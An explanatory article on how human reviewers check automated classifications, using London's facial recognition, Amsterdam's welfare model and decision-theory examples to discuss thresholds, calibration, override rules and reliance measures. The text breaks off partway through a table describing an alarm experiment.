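# Human Review of Machine Classifications: Labels, Confidence Displays and Overrides

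## Scores, thresholds and labels: what a human reviewer is shown

In human review of machine classifications, a person checks an automated system's conclusion about a case before anyone acts on it. Police forces, benefit offices, banks and hospitals all use some form of it. The system uses data about a case to compute a score, a number on a scale that people often read as the probability that the case belongs to some class, such as fraudulent claims. A threshold is a cut-off that turns the score into a label, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", "match" or "no match". The reviewer sees the output and may accept or overrule it. A final decision that differs from the output is an override.

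On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, walked past a police camera near London Bridge. The camera fed a live facial recognition system, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Thompson was not on the list, but his brother was. These details come from *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), in which the High Court rejected a claim by Thompson and a privacy campaigner against the force's current policy on these cameras.

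As the court described it, the software converts each face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for the faces on the watchlist, and computes a similarity score. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the software generates an alert. On the day Thompson walked past, the threshold was 0.6. Trained officers then look at the images and decide whether the match is "viable" and what to do about it. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after looking at a photograph of his passport on his phone and police records on his brother.

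An alert shows that a score passed 0.6, but not by how much. The court recorded a high level of facial similarity between the two brothers, so showing the officers the score might well have given them more reason to stop Thompson. The evidence that cleared him was separate from the score.

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model that computed a risk score for each welfare application from 15 features and flagged those scoring above 0.56 for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, whose journalists obtained the city's documents and test results, describes the pilot in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives the two labels, in machine translation, as "research-worthy" and "not research-worthy". An enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation.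 If it did, a colleague investigated; if not, it went back to the income department for ordinary processing.

At Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), staff decide on requests for benefit advances that a model has rated high risk. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, they are not shown a risk rating, and the department mixes in control cases to counter human bias. Staff also do not know that a model generated the referral, according to the model's fairness assessment. They therefore cannot defer to the model, though they can reach a different conclusion from it.

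### Choosing the threshold

Somebody has to pick the cut-off, and decision theory offers a standard way of doing it. Suppose the score p really is the probability that a welfare application is faulty. Investigating a sound application (a false positive) does some amount of harm, C_FP: in Amsterdam investigators could demand bank statements and visit people at home. Letting a faulty application through (a false negative) does harm C_FN. Count correct decisions as costless. Flagging then costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and not flagging costs p × C_FN, so it is better to flag whenever

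p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold is 0.5 if a needless investigation and a missed fault are equally bad, and 0.8 if the needless investigation is four times as bad. By this reasoning, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 would suit an office that thinks a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed fault.

In practice the weighing can be looser than that. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* advises British forces that use live facial recognition to catch as many true matches as possible while keeping false alerts to "acceptable levels", and leaves the officer responsible for the deployment to decide what is acceptable. Rotterdam used a ranking instead of a fixed threshold. Lighthouse Reports found in an earlier inquiry that, between 2017 and 2021, city officials ranked every welfare recipient by a fraud score between 0 and 1 and referred the top 10 percent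 for investigation. Whether a recipient was referred therefore depended partly on everyone else's scores.

Thresholds also change. London's police used a face-matching threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, 0.62 for part of July and 0.64 from 25 July. A face that scored 0.61 against the watchlist would have raised an alert in June but not in August.

However the threshold is set, reducing a score to one of two labels discards how far the score was from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, applications scoring 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, while one scoring 0.49 gets the opposite label even though its score is almost the same as the first. Cases close to the threshold on either side, such as 0.49 and 0.51, are called boundary cases. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, 49 in 100 flags at 0.51 are wrong, compared with 1 in 100 at 0.99. A reviewer who sees only the label can't tell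 these flags apart.

### Calibration, base rates and the worth of a flag

A model's scores can be read as probabilities only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Of the applications that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.7, about 70 in every 100 turn out to be faulty. A model can rank cases sensibly and still be badly calibrated.

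Some scores are not probabilities. A similarity score measures how alike two faces are, but the chance of a mistake also depends on other things, including how many faces are on the watchlist. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the London system at a threshold of 0.6, it found one false identification per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

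Amsterdam's problem was the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive. More than half of the past cases in Smart Check's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", but the city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the benefit population. Lighthouse Reports judged the model poorly calibrated for this reason, and thought the pilot's threshold was too low.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Assume that the scores were well calibrated on data where half the cases were positive, that 7% of cases in live use were positive, and that faulty and sound applications otherwise looked the same as before. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds behind every score by 0.07/0.93, so a score of 0.56 becomes a probability of about 9%, and a score of 0.99 becomes about 88%. These numbers are illustrative, because the 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, not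 a measured rate of faults. Such a shift would also change what the threshold means. The cut-off appeared to treat a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed fault, but in effect it would treat a needless investigation as about a tenth as bad as a missed fault, without anyone having decided that. In the pilot, the city mostly got more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find something, and it shelved the model in November 2023.

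The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, also depends on the base rate. Suppose a system flags 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and two offices each run it on 1,000 applications.

| | Office where 50% are faulty | Office where 7% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 400 | 56 |
| Sound but flagged | 50 | 93 |
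| Faulty but not flagged | 100 | 14 |
| Sound and not flagged | 450 | 837 |
| PPV | 400 of 450 (89%) | 56 of 149 (38%) |
| Overall accuracy | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 893 of 1,000 (89%) |

The system is the same across the columns. In the office with few faulty applications, its overall accuracy is higher, but most of its flags are wrong.

Real figures can mislead in the same way. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, London's cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false, according to the High Court's judgment. The per-face figure matters to a passer-by, but an officer reviewing an alert needs the second figure, which implies a PPV of about 98%. PPV also changes over time. The South West Londoner, using deployment records, reported that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. (Seven false alerts out of eight would give 87.5%, so the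 2020 figure may rest on very few alerts.) The threshold was 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, so a stricter threshold cannot explain much of the large improvement already visible in the 2024 figures.

PPV can also differ between groups of people who get the same label. When Amsterdam's first model flagged applicants, it was wrong 39.6% of the time for Dutch applicants and 33.3% of the time for non-Dutch applicants, which gives PPVs of about 60% and 67%.

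Overall accuracy is an average over many cases, so it differs from confidence in a single case. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right for 90% of patients and is checked by doctors who are right for 80%. Knowing the 90% figure does not help the doctors recognise the tool's mistakes, because it is the same for every patient. A calibrated score would distinguish a patient at 0.99 from one at 0.55. PPV is a narrower average than accuracy, since it covers only flagged cases, but it still combines boundary cases with obvious ones. The next section works through the arithmetic of how much a reviewer can do with either figure.

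### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means that a reviewer follows the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means that the reviewer rejects it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to use a system's output in place of one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where people miss something because the system did not flag it.

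A lawsuit in Kentucky alleges what would be an error of commission. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says a detective relied on the match alone, although the department's policy treats matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge has refused to dismiss the suit, but the detective's overreliance remains an allegation.

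Errors of omission are harder to see because nothing is flagged. Income staff in Amsterdam could still send an application to the enforcement department when Smart Check had not flagged it. An employee who assumed that "not research-worthy" meant an application had no problems, and stopped looking, would have made this kind of error. Officers in London have no chance to look further, because the software blurs the face of anyone who raises no alert and immediately deletes that person's biometric data. In an earlier appeal ruling on police cameras in South Wales, the court called such deletion "crucial" for privacy. That is hard to dispute, but deletion also prevents officers from recovering a missed match, so they can override the software only by rejecting a false alert.

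A reviewer can follow a wrong output without being biased. If 98 of every 100 alerts are correct, an officer who sensibly acts on all of them will act on two wrong ones. Showing automation bias requires evidence of whether and how the person checks outputs, and a single bad outcome is weak evidence of that.

### The conditions of a meaningful override

An override is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to make it, and when it depends on whether the system is wrong. Authority has little value by itself, since a reviewer who reversed every tenth case at random would produce many overrides but would be as likely to reverse any given correct classification as any given wrong one.

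This list resembles one by Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who require causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to authority, and epistemic access covers both information and competence. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the reviewer's state and motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as not being tired or drunk, and fitting intentions as wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues don't list time separately, but in practice reviewers often have too little of it.

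Information includes evidence beyond the output itself, such as the police record and passport photograph in Thompson's case. A benefits officer might need a letter that explains a strange bank balance.

Competence includes knowing when to trust the system and when to overrule it, and there is evidence that this is hard even when the system improves a person's accuracy. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) built models that predicted the outcomes of pretrial release and of loans, and asked laypeople recruited online to make predictions with the models' help. Nearly every way of presenting the model improved the participants' accuracy. But in no condition could they judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance to the model's performance. The participants were not judges or loan officers, and Green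 and Chen caution against applying the results directly to professionals.

Officers reviewing live facial recognition alerts can have long waits between alerts and perhaps very little time for each one. At a deployment in Ilford on 6 January 2026, the cameras detected an estimated 18,285 faces in six hours and produced 12 alerts, an average of one every half hour, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). While the person is walking away, an operator has to assess the alert and pass it to another officer, who makes the final decision. The College of Policing wants the software to be fast enough for officers to respond before the person has gone too far.

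A policy can let reviewers override a system and still favour acting on its output. The London policy forbids treating a stop as the automatic result of an alert, and an alert alone is not enough for an arrest. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to their assessment, so engagement is the default even though officers may decide against it. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, the system produced 12 false alerts, and in four of them the police did not engage with the person. The count alone is not enough to tell whether officers spotted all four mistakes or whether some of those people may have disappeared into the crowd.

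### Two things called "binary"

People who complain that a system is "binary" may mean that its output has only two values, as when it reduces a score to "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy". They may instead mean that the reviewer can give only two answers, as when a DWP employee must approve or decline a request for an advance.

How much a reviewer is told about the uncertainty of a case is separate from what the reviewer can do about it. A screen could show a score of 0.57 but offer only "accept" and "reject", and the reviewer would then know that the case was close but could only guess. Or the screen could show a bare label while the reviewer remains free to ask for documents, call the applicant or pass the file to a colleague. London's officers are somewhere in between. They first choose whether to engage, but engaging can mean asking a question or checking a record, and the policy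 tells them to make further enquiries before an arrest. Further enquiries settled the matter in Thompson's case. Adding a score to the screen would tell officers how close a case was, but it would not change their options for dealing with it.

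## What a reviewer can work out from a label and from a score

A reviewer who can only accept or reject an output has to decide how much contrary evidence is enough to reject it. Probability theory gives an exact answer for someone who reasons perfectly. Hardly any reviewers do this calculation while reviewing, but it is a useful standard for judging what information a screen should show and how well reviewers use that information.

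### The override rule

The rule is simplest when written in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that an application is faulty mean that three out of every four such applications are faulty, a probability of 0.75. The reviewer starts from the odds implied by the system's output, which are p/(1 − p) for a calibrated score p and PPV/(1 − PPV) for a bare "fraud" label.

Next comes the reviewer's private information, which is evidence that the score does not already reflect. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if the case is positive, divided by the probability of finding it if the case is negative. Suppose 20% of faulty applications and 80% of sound ones come with a bank letter explaining a strange balance. The letter's likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, so it counts against a flag. Bayes' rule combines the two:

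odds after the evidence = odds implied by the output × likelihood ratio.

The result then has to clear the cost-based threshold from the first section, which in odds is C_FP / C_FN. So the reviewer should override a flag when

odds implied by the output × likelihood ratio < C_FP / C_FN.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, and the reviewer should override whenever the flag is more likely to be wrong than right. For a case the system did not flag, the inequality reverses, and the reviewer should override if the evidence raises the odds above C_FP / C_FN.

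In London, 2.1% of face-matching alerts are false, so the odds that an alert is correct are about 47 to 1. Suppose an officer thinks the two faces look slightly different, and that this impression is five times as common with false alerts as with true ones. The odds fall to about 9 to 1, so the alert is still about 90% likely to be correct. If a needless stop and a missed match were equally bad, the officer would need evidence more than 47 times as common with false alerts as with true ones to justify letting the person go.

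### The independence assumption

The rule applies the same likelihood ratio at every score, which is valid only if the evidence is independent of the score given whether the application is faulty or sound. Among faulty applications, those scoring 0.95 must be as likely to come with a bank letter as those scoring 0.55, and the same must hold among sound applications.

Researchers who combine human and machine judgements by formula often assume that the two are independent given the true class. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) estimate how often a person gives each answer for each true class, then multiply the rates for the answer given by the model's calibrated probabilities. If a person calls 80% of sound applications sound, and 20% of faulty ones, an answer of "sound" divides the odds that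 the application is faulty by four. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that the independence assumption allows the same table of the person's answers to be used for every score. Kerrigan and colleagues describe the assumption as common in earlier work, and say that a joint model of the two predictions would need further assumptions and parameters.

The assumption fails when the reviewer and the system use the same information. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), a company gives a hiring manager recommendations computed from data about each applicant. The manager has private information, such as impressions from a conversation, but may also have read the CV that the algorithm used. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore allow any degree of overlap between the manager's information and the algorithm's.

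A reviewer may count the same evidence twice if the model has already used it. Suppose the model already had the contents of the bank letter when it gave an application 0.55. The right probability is still 0.55, but a reviewer who multiplies the odds by 1/4 because of the letter gets 0.23 and wrongly overrides. An officer comparing the two photographs behind a face-matching alert runs a similar risk, because a close resemblance can fool both the software and the officer. Police records on the brother, which helped to clear Shaun Thompson, were a different kind of evidence.

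However, rereading the system's own data can be useful when the reviewer sees only a label. The label omits most of the information in the score, so a reviewer who finds few warning signs in the file can reasonably guess that the case was close to the threshold. The reviewer wouldn't need to guess if the screen showed an accurate score.

### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated system flags 2,000 benefit applications, of which 1,000 score 0.55 and 1,000 score 0.95. Then 550 of the first group and 950 of the second are faulty, 1,500 in all, so a reviewer who sees only the label can infer a 0.75 probability that a flagged application is faulty. Suppose also that needless investigations and missed faults are equally bad, and that the bank letters described above, with their ratio of 1 to 4, are independent of the score once it is known whether an application is faulty.

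Of the flagged applications, 700 come with a letter, and of these 300 are faulty and 400 are sound. A reviewer who sees only labels starts from odds of 3 that an application is faulty and multiplies by 1/4 for the letter, which gives 0.75. Because this is below 1, the reviewer overrides all 700 flags and is wrong about 300 of them, or 43%. That error rate is high, but keeping all 700 flags would have raised it to 57%.

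A reviewer who sees the scores can separate the two groups. At a score of 0.55, the odds that the flag is correct are 1.22. The letter lowers them to 0.31, so the reviewer overrides the flag. At 0.95, the odds are 19 and the letter lowers them to 4.75, so the reviewer keeps the flag. The first group has 470 letters and the second has 230. The reviewer wrongly overrides 110 flags and wrongly keeps 40, for a total of 150 mistakes in 700 cases, or 21%.

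The advantage depends on how strong the evidence is. Throughout the table, 80% of sound applications have the letters, while the share of faulty applications that have them varies.

| Likelihood ratio of the letter | Flagged cases with a letter | Reviewer who sees only the label | Reviewer who sees the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1,000 | Overrides none; 40% wrong | Overrides the 0.55 cases; 26% wrong |
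| 1 to 4 | 700 | Overrides all; 43% wrong | Overrides the 0.55 cases; 21% wrong |
| 1 to 20 | 460 | Overrides all; 13% wrong | Overrides all; 13% wrong |

If the letter's likelihood ratio is 1 to 2, the label-only reviewer ends up with odds of 1.5 to 1 that a flag is correct and keeps every flag, including the boundary cases that the letter should have led them to override. If the ratio is 1 to 20, even a flag with a score of 0.95 has slightly less than an even chance of being correct, so both reviewers override every flag and the score makes no difference to their decisions.

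A reviewer who sees the score should overturn a flag at 0.55 if the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 0.82, and a flag at 0.95 if the ratio is below 1/19. A reviewer who sees only the label uses a single cut-off of 1/3 for both. This reviewer wrongly keeps flags at 0.55 when the ratio is between 1/3 and 0.82, and wrongly overturns flags at 0.95 when it is between 1/19 and 1/3. Outside those ranges, the two reviewers make the same decisions.

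Scores can matter even without any letter, if the reviewer weighs the mistakes differently from whoever set the threshold. A reviewer who thinks a needless investigation is twice as bad as a missed fault should override any flag when the odds of a fault are below 2, which includes every case scored 0.55. If the same reviewer sees only the label, the odds are 3 for every flagged case, so the reviewer keeps all the flags.

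### When a label is enough

A reviewer who sees only the label can still make a sound override if the evidence would outweigh even the highest score the system gives, as when a passport proves that someone is not the wanted person. An override can also be sound if the scores behind the label are close together, because their average then describes each case fairly well. If every flagged application scored between 0.73 and 0.77, the reviewer would learn very little more from seeing the exact score.

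Otherwise, the override may still be the best available choice on average, as it was with the letter of 1 to 4, but the reviewer will make avoidable mistakes in a group of cases they can't identify from the screen.

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the PPV, at least roughly. In the imaginary office from the first section, where 7% of applications are faulty, the PPV was 38%, or odds of 0.6 to 1. A reviewer there who weighs both mistakes equally should reject every flag that has no further evidence behind it, but one who takes "fraud" to mean "probably fraud" would accept them. A new threshold also changes which cases get the label, so the PPV can change while the screen looks the same. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this in their model, where a manager's response to "hire" may depend on whether the algorithm recommends hiring everybody or only a few.

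### Why a label cannot beat its score for an ideal reasoner

In the example, the score was sometimes useless but never harmful. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result of this kind. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares "experiments", meaning any sources of observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown truth. It calls one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker can attain with the first every level of risk they can attain with the second, whatever the available actions and their losses.

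He then showed that this holds whenever the second observation can be produced from the first without knowing the truth. A label meets this condition because anyone who has the score and the threshold can work it out. A reviewer who has both can therefore always act on the label alone, as a label-only reviewer would. An ideal reasoner will act differently only when doing so is better on average. A reviewer who sees only "fraud" can't tell whether the score was 0.55 or 0.95.

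Blackwell also proved that the ranking still holds when both sides of the comparison receive the same additional, independent evidence. This matters for human review because overrides exist to let reviewers use their private information. In a later paper, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell extended the theory beyond experiments with finitely many outcomes. He showed that for problems with two possible truths, such as faulty and sound, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives.

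"More informative" here means at least as useful, and sometimes the extra detail is worth nothing. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example with two possible truths and three signals. The first signal appears 60% of the time under one truth and 10% under the other, the third appears 10% and 60% of the time, and the middle one appears 30% of the time under both. A coarser version replaces the middle signal with one of the outer two, chosen by a coin toss, which leaves two signals that are each right 75% of the time.

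Suppose the two possible answers are equally likely to be correct and both mistakes are equally bad. A person who sees one of three possible signals is wrong 25% of the time, and so is a person who sees one of two. The middle of the three signals shows that the case is a toss-up, but that doesn't help a person who has nothing else to go on. If each person also gets an independent clue that is right two times in three, the person with three signals uses it whenever the middle one appears, and their error rate drops to 20%. The person with two signals never acts on the clue, because either signal is stronger, so their error rate stays at 25%. The finer signal is valuable because it shows when to use the other evidence. By the same reasoning, a benefits reviewer who has no private information and agrees with the threshold gains nothing from seeing a score.

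The theorem compares a score only with the label computed from it. It does not imply that a weak model's score is better than a strong model's label, because nobody can compute the strong model's label from the weak model's score. It also does not cover a screen that replaces the score with new information, such as a reason for the flag.

It is also a theorem about ideal reasoners, and real reviewers can fall short in several ways. They may misread the score. Under the first section's assumptions about Amsterdam, a score of 0.56 meant about 9%, so taking it at face value would have badly misled a reviewer. They may also be short of time, or give the evidence the wrong weight. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported the accuracy of people alone, algorithms alone and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people were the most accurate in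 only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess add that in many of the studies, people adopted recommendations in noisy and biased ways.

A reviewer may also have different aims from the organisation. Blackwell's theorem concerns how well decision-makers can do by their own standards. A manager who prefers applicants he gets on with could use a detailed score to serve that preference, and the company might be better off giving him less detail. The theorem is therefore compatible with experiments, described later, in which people made better decisions with labels than with scores. It implies that in such cases the score contained at least as much information as the label, and that people made worse decisions with the score because of how they used it or what they wanted.

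### What an override rate leaves out

Organisations that want to know whether their reviewers help often have one figure available, the share of outputs that reviewers overrule. A later section gives the rates found in courts and public services. The worked example shows how little they can learn from this figure. The table covers all 2,000 flagged applications, including those without a letter, and adds a reviewer who overrides at random.

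| Reviewer | Flags overridden | Wrong flags kept | Right flags overridden | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Ideal, sees only labels | 35% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ideal, sees scores | 23.5% | 28% | 7% | 12.5% |
| Overrides at random | 23.5% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 37% |

The last two reviewers override equally often, but one makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the other. The better-informed of the two ideal reviewers overrides less often, so a rise in overrides isn't necessarily an improvement. An override rate near zero could mean that reviewers accept everything without checking, or that the system is accurate and reviewers rarely see evidence against its classifications.

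To tell these apart, an organisation has to find out which flags were right, and overrides tend to make that harder. In Amsterdam, nobody investigated the flagged applications that enforcement employees sent back, so those flags went untested. An office could test overridden flags by fully investigating a random sample of them, but some of the people investigated will have done nothing wrong.

### Counting overreliance and underreliance

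When the correct answer is known, researchers usually count cases of overreliance and underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found no settled way to measure it. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. They point out that readers can't tell from either figure whether the person was right to agree or to switch.

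Ten of the experiments used the usual count. But a person who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, so another ten used a method by Schemmer and colleagues, which requires each person to answer before seeing the advice. The method considers only two situations. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer. The remaining two experiments followed Cabitza and colleagues, who assess whether the technology helped or harmed the final decision.

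The same behaviour can give very different results depending on how it is measured. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the advice is wrong on 20 of them. On 8 of the 20, the person had already given the same wrong answer and keeps it. On the other 12, the person was right at first but switches to the wrong answer in 6. The usual count gives overreliance of 14 in 20, or 70%. Relative self-reliance is 6 in 12, or 50%, because the person kept 6 of the 12 answers that were right at first. A formula for overreliance in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides the harmful switches by all first answers that differed from the advice. If there were 30 of these, overreliance is 6 in 30, or 20%.

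These measures are also hard to use outside an experiment, because a case file will rarely record what the reviewer thought before seeing the system's output. The experiments themselves differed from office work, since 20 of the 22 used lay participants and 7 simulated the AI.

A deeper problem is that all these counts are based on how decisions turned out. In the override table, the ideal reviewer with scores kept 28% of the wrong flags and the label-only reviewer kept 20%, so the first is more overreliant by the usual count. Yet each of those decisions was the best anyone could have made on the evidence. Some wrong flags score 0.95 and come with no letter, and a sensible person will accept them.

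### Relying too much, and relying in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the research. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like overreliance.

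Most of a reviewer's mistakes can come from accepting wrong advice even when their overrides do more harm than good. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer overrides it six times, correcting two mistakes and spoiling four right answers. Eight of the reviewer's 12 final mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, so overreliance seems to be the main problem. But the reviewer would have made only ten mistakes by never overriding the system.

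Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which the person ends up following the AI, counting only cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own earlier judgement. They compare the person's results with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever is better. The benchmark is what an ideal reasoner would achieve by choosing between the AI's recommendation and the person's judgement in each case. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that collaboration could add.

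In the benefits example, suppose the reviewer alone would judge a case "sound" when there is a letter and "faulty" when there is none. Following that judgement produces 400 mistakes in 2,000 cases, and following every flag produces 500. The baseline is the lower of the two, 400. The ideal reviewer with scores makes 250 mistakes, which is the benchmark. Collaboration could therefore prevent at most 150 mistakes.

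Two reviewers, Anna and Ben, fall short of the benchmark for different reasons. Anna overrides the flag in all 700 disagreements and makes 400 mistakes. No one who always overrides the flag in a disagreement could do better, so her whole shortfall of 150 comes from her reliance level. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Ben follows the flag in 230 disagreements, exactly as many as the ideal reviewer, so he would look ideal if judged by his override rate alone. But he picks those 230 at random and makes about 433 mistakes. His whole shortfall of 183 comes from following the wrong flags, which is discrimination loss (in the sense of telling cases apart).

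The two kinds of loss suggest different remedies. Guo and colleagues propose telling people about the AI's overall accuracy when their general level of trust is wrong, and helping them see where it is likely to fail when they can't tell good advice from bad. The first remedy needs some care, because Anna already behaves exactly like the ideal label-only reviewer and would make more mistakes if she followed more flags without seeing the scores. Her level of reliance is wrong only by the standard of someone who has the scores, so the way to correct it would be to show them to her.

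Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues found that the AI's explanations did not improve results, and suspected that the explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this worsened their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

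In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained very little from their judgements, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying collaboration. Participants did better when told the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, so the difference came from how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

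In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to relying on the AI the ideal amount than those who saw its prediction from the start, but they were slightly worse at telling which predictions to follow.

It is less certain how large the discrimination losses are than that they exist. To find the benchmark, Guo and colleagues need to know how often the AI and the person are right in cases that look the same, but in data like these nearly every case is unique. Their main calculation assumes the ideal reasoner could have foreseen the outcomes in the data, which sets the benchmark too high and can count bad luck as a failure to discriminate. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets the benchmark too low, and report that their conclusions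 held. The method also works only when the person is choosing between two recommendations, and it can't distinguish misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself.

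## Two-level and graded alarms

An alarm is a label shown to someone busy with another task. In a cockpit or a chemical plant, a light turns red when a score passes a threshold, and anyone on duty who ignores it overrides the system. Psychologists have run experiments on such overrides since at least the 1980s, and some experiments tested whether people do better when the alarm has more than two levels.

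### The cry-wolf effect

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low, because missing a real emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. When emergencies are rare, this makes most alarms false. People who have experienced many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly if at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly if only 25% were.

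By the override rule in the previous section, a person who has no other evidence and thinks both mistakes equally bad should ignore every alarm if the PPV is below 0.5, and act on every alarm if it is above 0.5. Many people instead respond to about the same share of alarms as are true, a habit known as probability matching. If 80% of alarms are true, responding to a random 80% of them is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while acting on every alarm is right 80% of the time.

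In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative to two-level alarms, the likelihood alarm, which uses three or more levels to show how probable an event is. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether the numbers on a second display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. The results, from only four participants, suggested that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily giving them more to attend to. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), people with graded alarms responded to fewer alarms overall but were better at picking out the true ones, especially when they were busy.

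### One, two or three thresholds

Researchers usually describe alarms with signal detection theory. Suppose a factory checks containers of a chemical, and its control system scores each container on the strength of the evidence for a fault. Among sound containers, the scores form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among faulty containers, they form a bell curve with the same spread and a higher average. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity index, d′. Because the curves overlap, some sound containers score higher than some faulty ones, so any alarm threshold will lead to mistakes.

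The hit rate is the share of faulty containers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that do. Researchers compute d′ from these two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% give a d′ of 2.56. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

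A binary alarm has one threshold. Adding a second, higher threshold splits the alerts into weaker warnings and stronger alarms, and a third splits the warnings again. The table shows this for 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, when d′ is 1.7. The counts follow from the design of an experiment described below, and the thresholds are approximate.

| Strength of evidence | Faulty | Sound | Binary | Three-stage | Four-stage |
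|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | 14 | 2 | Red | Red | Red |
| 1.0 to 1.8 | 9 | 9 | Red | Yellow | Amber |
| −0.1 to 1.0 | 6 | 28 | Red | Yellow | Yellow |
| Below −0.1 | 1 | 31 | Green | Green | Green |

All three systems use the same evidence and give an alert for the same 68 containers. The binary system shows red for all of them, although the chance of a fault is 88% in the top row and 18% in the third.

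### An experiment with three alarm systems

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave each of 44 students one of these systems. About six containers a minute passed through a simulated control station, and for each one the student had five seconds to click "repair" or let it go. At the same time, the students worked out how much of various chemicals to order. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each wrong decision about a container, whichever kind of mistake they made. After a practice round, the researchers told the students the true PPV of each kind of alert.

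The students had no information about a container other than the alert. They could not open it, look at a reading or ask anyone.

| System | Alert | PPV | Number of alerts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 0.43 | 68 | 38 |
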